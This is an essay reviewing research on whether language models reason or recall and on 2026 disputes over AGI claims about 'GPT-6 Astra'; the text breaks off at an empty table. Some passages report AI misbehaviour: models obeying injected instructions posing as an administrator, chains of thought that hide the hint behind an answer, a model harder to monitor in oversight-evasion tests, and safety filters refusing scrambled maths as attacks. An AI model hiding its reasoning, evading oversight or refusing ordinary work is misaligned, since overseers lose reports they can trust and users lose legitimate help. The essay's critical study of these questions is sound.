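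Comparing models with people can strengthen or weaken the case that a model is relying on recall. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took puzzles in which the number of workers affects how much they produce, and changed them so that the people walk together and their number doesn't affect the distance they cover. Human participants found the new problems easier, but the models did much worse, and 52.8% of their wrong answers still used the number of people in the calculation. This is good evidence that the wording triggered a recalled method, at least in models from 2024.

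*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined a study in which people had understood simple English sentences better than models did. The original study had let people reread the sentences. Without rereading, human accuracy was 73%, below GPT-4's 81%, so the result of a comparison with people can depend on the conditions under which they are tested.

### What the newer tests found

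*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the part of GSM-Symbolic that changes names and numbers, using 20 of the original open-weight models. Its statistical method doesn't treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought the ranges were similar. Once Długosz and colleagues corrected for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

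They then varied the format of the worked examples to find out what was going wrong. For phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the model probably had trouble with large numbers. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models reproduced patterns from their training data.

A non-significant result doesn't show that scores didn't drop, because a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a real loss of two or three points. The reanalysis also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had lowered scores the most, and covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It weakens the general claim that language models can't reason, but gives less support to the claim that they can.

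Writing programs isn't a general solution either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that hands the arithmetic to a program was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. If a model translates the problem into the wrong program, the answer will be wrong even if the computer runs the program correctly.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests with graded changes, such as increasing numbers of typing errors or irrelevant sentences. It tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, noise and odd formatting well. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the text contained conflicting instructions. They also all did badly on problems with an impossible premise, because they calculated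 an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible.

The captain's age problem suggests that people might also do badly on the impossible premises. Some of the conflicting instructions were to disregard the task or were presented as coming from an administrator. A model that obeys them gives the wrong answer according to the key, but it may have correctly inferred what the latest instruction asked for, so these results are hard to interpret too.

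*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest models of these newer studies. It scrambles the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, for example by reversing each word or by writing the problem up and down the columns of a grid. The prompts include instructions for undoing the change, except for one method that only inserts double negations.

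| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal doesn't show that a model can't solve the problem. The open-weight models attempted the problems, but the scrambling also broke words into unfamiliar tokens, so some of them may have failed at reading the problem rather than at reasoning about it.

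The good results of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are ambiguous too. Unscrambling a problem restores the published text without changing the answer, so a model that had memorized the AIME solutions could decode the question and recall the answer. Changing the numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, rules this out because it changes the answer.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and new problems. If it does worse on the new ones, they may just be harder, but human scores can help to check this. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models did worse. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data, although the two years could also differ in ways that affect only models.

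### A thousand moves without a slip

Because of such doubts, Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens.

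On small puzzles, models that wrote no long chain of thought did at least as well as models that wrote one. On medium puzzles, the long chains helped. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. Near that point, the models that wrote long chains began to shorten them, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

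But a collapse in accuracy is also what we should expect from a solver that knows the procedure perfectly and occasionally slips. A tower of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. If the solver gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the solution, it finishes with probability

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Discs | Moves | Finishes if 99% of moves are right | 99.9% | 99.99% |
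|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost never | almost never | 4% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve almost every five-disc puzzle but almost no twelve-disc puzzles, using the same procedure. So a collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles doesn't show that the solver lacks the procedure.

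This doesn't show that the solver has the procedure, either. One could test that by starting the solver in the middle of a game and asking only for the next move. If it does as well with 15 discs as with 5, it has the procedure but fails to carry it out thousands of times in a row. If it does worse with each added disc, it may have learned to solve only small towers.

Slips don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Training may discourage very long answers, or the models may have been unable to work out how to continue. The curve of final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

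### The replies to Apple

Critics objected that some models had run out of tokens. This must be true for the largest towers, since a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move with 15 discs. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens, the limit leaves room for solutions with at most 12 discs. But at that rate a 10-disc solution needs only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures there.

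*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The paper presents this as proof of intact reasoning. The result shows that listing the moves was part of the problem, but it does little to distinguish reasoning from recall, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could easily have memorized.

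The river puzzle had a worse flaw. Actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in all the larger versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with this boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The models therefore scored zero on unsolvable problems, and would have scored zero even if they had correctly answered that no solution exists.

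This doesn't explain all of the models' failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, although it almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had little to recall. The comment instead argues that a simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search among several options. These explanations lead to different predictions about a new puzzle that has a simple rule and has never appeared on the web. If the model fails it, Shojaee and colleagues are probably right.

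When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* restricted the river puzzle to solvable cases, models solved it with more than 100 pairs. A boat that holds four is enough for any number of pairs, which makes the puzzle much easier. With the Tower of Hanoi, models still had difficulty at around eight discs, even when they could work through the solution in stages. The limit on output therefore explains only part of the models' failures.

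Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and had several fresh copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers had supplied the rule for choosing a move, so the result shows that a model can apply a rule very reliably, but doesn't show that it can find one.

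It also suggests that the earlier parts of a long answer interfere with the later ones. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. If a model's earlier text interferes with its later steps, the error rate rises as the solution gets longer, and accuracy collapses even earlier than in the table above.

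### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist yet, so testing it on unsolved mathematics problems should rule out the simplest kind of recall, provided the problems really are unsolved.

An AI system can appear to have solved an open problem when it has only found a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

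A better case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728 with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this a milestone because nobody could find the result in the literature, though people did find similar results with similar proofs. It is therefore very unlikely that the systems recalled the answer, but they may well have recalled a method and adapted it to a new case, as human mathematicians often do.

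Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This helps a lot, since a language model's proof may look convincing but contain a fatal gap. But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because there are no negative ones. Such conventions can make a careless translation of a hard problem trivial, and a valid proof of that translation would not solve the original problem.

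For that reason, OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company's own systems both found and formalized, still counts as unverified. Before anyone uses it as evidence about reasoning, mathematicians outside the company should confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the complete proof passes the checker. Any announced result without a public proof should get the same checks.

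We also need to know how many problems a system tried. If it attempts 700 and solves two, the two proofs are still valid, but they don't support a claim that it usually solves such problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, has compiled unsolved problems for which a program can check proposed solutions. With a fixed list like this, we can count failures as well as successes.

A confirmed solution to an open problem is strong evidence for reasoning in the first sense, reaching correct conclusions on new problems. It is much weaker evidence about the process that produced the solution. A system might generate thousands of candidate proofs, most of them nonsense, and use a checker to find the one that works. There are far too many possible proofs for blind guessing to succeed, so something must steer the search towards promising steps. But the finished proof doesn't show whether that something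 is inference or a well-trained sense of what proofs usually look like.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The chain of thought is itself output, so a model could in principle reach its answer some other way and write plausible steps to support it.

Changing a step in a model's written reasoning can test whether its answer depends on that step. Suppose a model is asked what a farmer earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 7 of them and sells the rest for $2 each. It writes "16 − 7 = 9". We replace the 9 with an 8 and let it continue. If it answers $16, the written step determined the answer. If it answers $18, either it had the result from somewhere else or it noticed the mistake and corrected it. Correcting the mistake would be fairly good evidence of reasoning, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret unless the model also mentions the correction. Golikov and colleagues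 cite two 2026 studies that inserted errors into chains of thought in this way and found that the errors can derail a model, which suggests that in those cases, at least, the written steps affect the answer.

A model's chain of thought can also leave out what caused its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In the remaining cases, the chain of thought presented some other route to an answer that the hint had caused.

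Højer's remark that nonsensical chains can help is based on *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Stechly and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search and then the path. They trained other models on examples whose steps came from a different maze. These models wrote steps unrelated to the maze they were given, yet they found correct paths about as often as the first models, and sometimes more often.

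A correct answer after invalid steps doesn't count against reasoning in the first sense, because the conclusion is correct, or in the second, which requires only text in the form of steps. It does count against the claim that the model reached the answer by the inference it wrote down. People often use that claim to establish reasoning in the third sense, an internal process that follows the structure of the inference. A valid process might still have taken place inside the network without appearing in the text, but supporting that requires examining the network's internals.

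A flawless chain of thought does not prove that the model followed those steps to reach its answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists spurious rationales among the failures that recur across different kinds of task.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have learned the connection between Dallas and Austin as a single fact. But the researchers found a pattern of activations that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had evidently used an intermediate conclusion, that Dallas is in Texas, to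 reach its answer. The third meaning of reasoning requires this kind of evidence.

In the same study, the model calculated the sum of 36 and 59 correctly, but by a different method from the one it described. It estimated the rough size of the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

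Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, return to the kiwis. They wrote new problems with irrelevant clauses, since the original ones are not public, and studied what happens in the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They found four stages:

| Stage | Complete by layer | In the duck problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the details of the story | 22 | some amount, minus what is used, times a price |
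| Plan the operations | 36 | $(x - y) \cdot u$ |
| Insert the numbers | 40 | $(16 - 7) \cdot 2$ |
| Calculate | 80 | 18 |

Part of the evidence comes from simple classifiers used to detect information in the activations. At layer 22, their accuracy at detecting names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, which is close to chance. They could first detect the numbers at layer 40, and the final answer only in later layers.

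To locate the mistake, Qu and Gomes paired each problem that the model got wrong with a version it got right, in which a harmless clause replaced the misleading one. Copying activations from the harmless version into the run with the misleading one fully restored the correct version's behaviour up to layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36. The error must therefore arise between those layers, while the model plans the operations. The model processes the story correctly and can do the arithmetic, but it plans a subtraction that doesn't belong.

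They also identified 297 attention heads that seemed to respond to the misleading clause. Attention heads are components that carry information from one token to another. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had always solved, while switching off 297 random heads reduced it only to 98%. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that worked against the misleading clause repaired 51% of the failures, while doubling the output of a similar number of random heads repaired 19%.

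These numbers are impressive, but the random heads came from other layers, so the comparison shows that the planning layers matter. It is less clear that these particular heads matter more than their neighbours, especially as they make up about a third of the heads in those layers. It is also odd that doubling the heads that favoured the misleading clause repaired 33% of the failures. Qu and Gomes explain that each head also does other things.

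If this is right, Mirzadeh and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from the wrong answers. A model can work through a problem in orderly, separate stages and still subtract the small kiwis, because misleading details can easily cause an error in one of the stages. The result supports the claim that this model reasons, in the third sense, on grade-school problems, and replications in two smaller models also support this.

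It doesn't show where the plan comes from. The planning stage may work out which operations the situation requires, or it may pick the plan that usually goes with problems of this shape, which would be recall of a method. One could try to distinguish these with problems that are worded like one familiar type but require the plan of another, such as the problem about people who walk together, and check which plan appears by layer 36.

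## How much of the disagreement about AGI is about words?

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6 Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Neither named a test that Astra had passed. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there.

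Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus argued that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI and that good benchmark results don't show general ability.

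But Marcus didn't deny that Astra was good. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes his first impressions that it looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He even felt vindicated, because he has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he believed that Astra builds them. If Brockman and Marcus agree on much of what Astra can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, they may mean different things by the word.

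It is hard to tell what Brockman meant by AGI. AGI Society wrote that he specified no definition. The Next Web wrote that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it described as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter actually requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a phrase that Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes correctly. Fortune's launch report (2026) changed "most" to "all" and required the system only to match people. A system that beats people at 60% of paid work and can't do the rest might satisfy the charter but would fail Fortune's version.

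### Which definitions does Astra meet?

On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee and employment tests, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design, and covers Atari games, robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories.

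For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models. It found evidence about Astra in several other areas, such as computer use, science and programming, but says other proposed dimensions of general intelligence "have not been directly evaluated" on Astra. The comparison also doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because no test for AGI is generally accepted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the "general" in the name.

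Some people also judge AGI by standards that never became tests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a researcher who used the term early on, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less.

These are the verdicts that the public evidence on Astra seems to support as of early October 2026:

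| What AGI requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doing many things without direct training for them (Agüera y Arcas) | learned unfamiliar games without instructions | met |
| Outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | very high scores in advanced mathematics and computer security | met |
| "Emerging AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | stronger than the 2023 models that already had this rating | met |
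| "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | no comparison with skilled adults across a broad set of tasks | not tested |
| Full marks in all ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | no published profile | not tested |
| Learning every skill that people can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | results on simple games only | not tested |
| Passing as human in a text chat | evidence from earlier models only | not tested |
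| Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | no published attempt | not tested |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | can't nurse, cook or build without a body | not met |
| Learning better than people from far less reading (Bach) | trained with more than 100,000 chips, surely on far more text than anyone reads | not met |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | nobody fixed the tasks, weights or comparison class | cannot be tested as worded |
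| High universal intelligence | nobody can compute the score, and no threshold exists | cannot be tested as worded |
| Broad, roughly human-level ability | "broad" and "roughly" have no limits | cannot be tested as worded |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. For example, someone could call the charter's definition "not tested", since testers could choose reasonable weights and run the test. OpenAI's own *GDPval* would have been a start. The newsletter essay *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that neither the launch announcement nor the system card included a *GDPval* score. The essay fairly adds that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI, and that omitting the score doesn't disprove it. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version, on which Astra ranked well below its predecessor's position, though this version only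 ranks models against each other.

None of the definitions that Astra meets can support the claim that AGI arrived *with* Astra, because older models met them too. *Levels of AGI* gave older models its "Emerging" rating in 2023, and that same year Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here. So if Brockman was using one of these definitions, he was right that "we're there", but AGI had arrived several years earlier.

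### The same claim a year earlier

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published an exercise that offers a comparison with the evidence from 2024 and 2025. It examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems counted as AGI under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, a psychological profile or learning new skills. The economic definitions did not settle the question. Aguilera Briones also included a position that rejects the yes-or-no question.

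The newer evidence has mostly changed the table's "no" answers to "unknown". The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 were a good reason to deny that AI could learn new skills as people do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have removed that reason, but its games cover only a small part of what people can learn. GPT-5 clearly failed to meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but nobody has published a score for Astra. The economic question is about as open as before.

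Aguilera Briones also explains why the claim sounds stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match a "well-educated adult" across ten domains. The claim keeps that impressive comparison but replaces the ten domains with "many cognitive tasks", which is much easier to satisfy.

Aguilera Briones chose, sorted and scored the definitions alone, and someone who sorted them differently might get a different pattern.

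The framework, called DAF-AGI, also includes an audit of who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition later. A criterion can be true even if its author profits from it, but we might not want that author to decide when it applies, just as we wouldn't let a car maker write and administer its own crash test.

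Huang would do badly in such an audit. In another Fortune report (2026), Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does. According to The Next Web, Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and the post that announced AGI included a promise that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would come online. Brockman's company wrote the charter, and OpenAI and Microsoft have scrapped their AGI clause, so no contract between them requires outside experts to verify a declaration of AGI. Marcus isn't quite neutral either, because he has a public bet on what AI will be able to do.

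### Chalmers's method: ban the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to find out whether a disagreement is about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence that one side accepts and the other rejects, and that was part of the original dispute, the dispute isn't merely verbal. If they can't find one, it probably is.

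William James gave an example of a verbal dispute. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree, but the squirrel keeps moving so that its belly always faces him, with the trunk in between. Does the man go round the squirrel? Some say yes, because he is first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west. Others say no, because he never gets to its side or its back. Once they stop saying "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment.

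Chalmers notes that many disputes are only partly verbal, and that when we ban a disputed term, people can run out of other words for what they mean. Suppose someone says that AGI means a machine that really thinks. If we ban "AGI", they use "think", and if we ban that too, they may turn to "understand" or "mind" until they have no alternatives left. Chalmers doesn't conclude that such people disagree only about words, since some concepts may be too basic to explain in other terms. But if they can't connect the concept to anything observable, no experiment will help them settle the disagreement.

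If Brockman and Marcus couldn't say "AGI", Brockman might say that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does and complete long professional tasks, since Fortune reports that he sees computer use as a possible start of the "AGI era". Marcus might say that Astra has improved greatly at some things, such as programming, but that nobody has shown that it can cope with whatever work comes along. Both statements could be true, but they do suggest some questions of fact.

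One question is how reliable Astra is on unfamiliar work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. Astra's rate of made-up answers was 4.2% in OpenAI's own tests and 51% in those of Artificial Analysis. These rates are so far apart that the two tests must measure quite different things, and neither shows how often Astra would make something up in an ordinary office. To find out, researchers could collect 100 assignments from companies whose documents aren't public, give them to Astra and to experienced employees, and have other professionals grade the results without knowing which work was Astra's.

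Another question is whether Astra can learn something and retain it. Suppose someone tells it that a client always wants invoices in two currencies, and four weeks later asks it to write that client an invoice. A new employee would probably remember. Brockman and Marcus would first have to agree on whether Astra may keep notes, since a system that keeps good notes might do well at this without any change in the model. After that, the result would be easy to check.

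They could also disagree about how much supervision Astra needs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. An employer could count how often someone has to step in during a week of its work.

The method also helps with vaguer complaints. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. "Creative spark" is no easier to test than "AGI". But if we ban that phrase too, Goertzel might say that Astra doesn't produce ideas that specialists find both new and useful, and a panel of specialists could look for counterexamples.

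Suppose Brockman and Marcus both expect Astra to do 70 of the 100 assignments acceptably, forget about the invoices and need help twice a day. If they still argue about whether it is AGI, that argument is verbal. Chalmers suggests splitting the word into separate terms in such cases. We could call a system AGI₁ if it can do most professional computer work with some supervision, and AGI₂ if it also works reliably without supervision and retains what it learns. Brockman might be right that Astra is AGI₁, and Marcus might be right that it isn't AGI₂.

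Now suppose that Brockman predicts 95 acceptable assignments and Marcus predicts 40. Then they have a real disagreement, and the experiment can show whose prediction is closer. It is hard to tell from their public statements which of these situations they are in, because the September exchange contains no such numbers. But their statements are mostly compatible, so at least a large part of the quarrel seems to be about the word "AGI".

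### Why people care about the word

A dispute about words can still matter. Whether a killing counts as "murder" makes a great difference to the defendant, even if everyone agrees about what happened. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, and that this decision can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a general account of such words, including "democracy" and "art", in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People use these words both to describe something and to praise it, and they can disagree about which parts of it matter most. In a democracy, one person may care most about the power to vote a government out, and another about citizens taking part in decisions all year round. More facts about a country won't settle their disagreement, because it is about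 what deserves the praise.

"Intelligence" resembles these words in several ways. Aguilera Briones therefore expects that more evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument over AGI, but leaves open whether the term meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that rival users of the term recognize a common exemplar. Human beings might be that exemplar, though Bach and Goertzel would surely object that human intelligence is nothing special.

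In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related criticism of AI research. They argue that talk of AGI creates an illusion of agreement about the goal and makes choices about values look like technical ones. Someone who defines AGI by paid work, for example, has chosen not to count unpaid work such as caring for a parent at home. They recommend that researchers state more specific goals, accept that several are worthwhile, and include more people in choosing them.

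Testing can't settle how much care work should count, but we can often separate that choice from the facts. If testers publish a system's results for each task, a nurse and an investor can weight the tasks differently and still agree on every result, even if their totals differ. Contested words also have clear cases. People argue about what makes a country a democracy, but hardly anyone thinks an absolute monarchy is one. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't AGI under any plausible set of values.

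### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will suddenly transform the economy. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which either explodes or doesn't, and which had immediate consequences. A capable AI system changes little until companies have built products with it and reorganized their work, which takes years. On this view, the day someone declares AGI hardly matters, because nothing in particular happens as a result.

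Even the two men who announced AGI in September agree with part of this. Brockman said that AGI had not come in one big moment, according to Fortune. TechSpot reports that Huang called the milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter that ended in the summer.

But some thresholds matter before a technology spreads. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. One group with access to such a model could do a lot of damage even if ordinary companies hadn't changed how they work, and OpenAI restricted access for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a threshold for hacking, not for AGI, and that it was useful because OpenAI specified which ability it covered. That reply seems right to me about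 the word "AGI", but it weakens the more general claim that capability matters only once it has spread.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego. They answer yes, arguing that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. They also argue that since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, we should judge machines the same way. By this standard they consider the evidence sufficient, including GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test and strong results in mathematics, science and programming.

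The comment contrasts this with a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Some of this disagreement may be about what "AGI" means, since researchers who take it to mean a machine that can replace any expert would answer "unlikely" even if they agreed with all the comment's claims about current models.

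Agüera y Arcas reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but a model has to learn a lot about the world, as well as grammar, to do it well. He suggests that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering language. Musser points out that this is false for people. Some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way.

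Human abilities come in a bundle. If a colleague explains a hard theorem clearly, we can safely assume that she will also remember our conversation tomorrow. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that the abilities of AI systems aren't bundled in the same way. So the same performance is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. The *Nature* comment can still be right by its own standard, which doesn't require the whole bundle, but a reader who hears "human-level intelligence" will probably expect it.

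### Useful from afar

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more forgiving of the term. He thinks a vague word like AGI is useful from a distance but fails close up. A sailor fifty kilometres out can steer by "the mountain", but a surveyor marking where it begins needs a different kind of description.

Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow programs, and "AGI" was a good enough name for what a few others wanted to build. Researchers didn't yet need to decide whether a machine that forgets its conversations would count as AGI, because no one was close to building a machine that could hold a conversation.

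A vague definition of AGI becomes a problem when people have to keep promises they made while AGI seemed distant. OpenAI put AGI in its charter in 2018, and a good deal of money later depended on the word. Anyone who uses a vague term in a plan or contract because the event seems distant should also agree on how to replace the term when the event gets closer.

### Moved criteria and corrected ones

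People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics keep moving the goalposts. Musser confirms that after each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, the field used to redefine the boundary so that machines stayed on the other side. Now the leading AI companies are trying to erase the boundary, so criteria can become looser as well as stricter.

Changing a criterion can be legitimate. Suppose a system needs 90 out of 100 to pass an exam and gets 92, but the examiners then discover that the answer key was wrong on several questions, and the corrected score is 88. Their reason for correcting the key has nothing to do with who passed, and they would have had to correct it even if that had raised the score from 88 to 92. They also have to regrade everybody else. It would be cheating if they instead kept the key and raised the pass mark to 95 because they don't believe a machine could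 deserve to pass.

Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in his reply to Huang he referred to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester objects that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The charge is only partly fair, because Marcus published the tasks at the end of 2024, before both the definition and Astra, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

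It matters which of the two he uses, though. Marcus and his co-author Miles Brundage described success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that a system that falls short lacks it. If nearly every human would fail some of the tasks, failing them shows little about whether a system is at the human level. Marcus would have had a better argument with the definition he helped to write, under which a single domain below full marks refutes a claim of AGI, but someone would have to grade Astra first.

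Huang's criterion is harder to follow. TechSpot reports that he had already made a claim about AGI in March, pointing to the success of an AI agent called OpenClaw and saying that an AI could run a $1 billion company. If AGI was here in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. He may have raised his standard in between, but he didn't say what the new one was, so nobody can tell whether he had a good reason to change it.

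## How can a claim be worded so that later evidence decides it?

Nobody can hold Huang to a criterion he never stated. Forecasters and people who bet on AI have to be more careful, because someone eventually has to decide whose prediction was right. Some of them wrote down criteria for AGI years ago, but even those have had problems.

### Four conditions for "weakly general AI"

In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus, where users predict dates and probabilities, opened the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question defines AGI as a single software system that meets four conditions, all easy for a typical college-educated person. The site later changed "AGI" in the title to "weakly general AI", which describes the conditions better.

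| Condition | Do current systems appear to meet it? |
|---|---|
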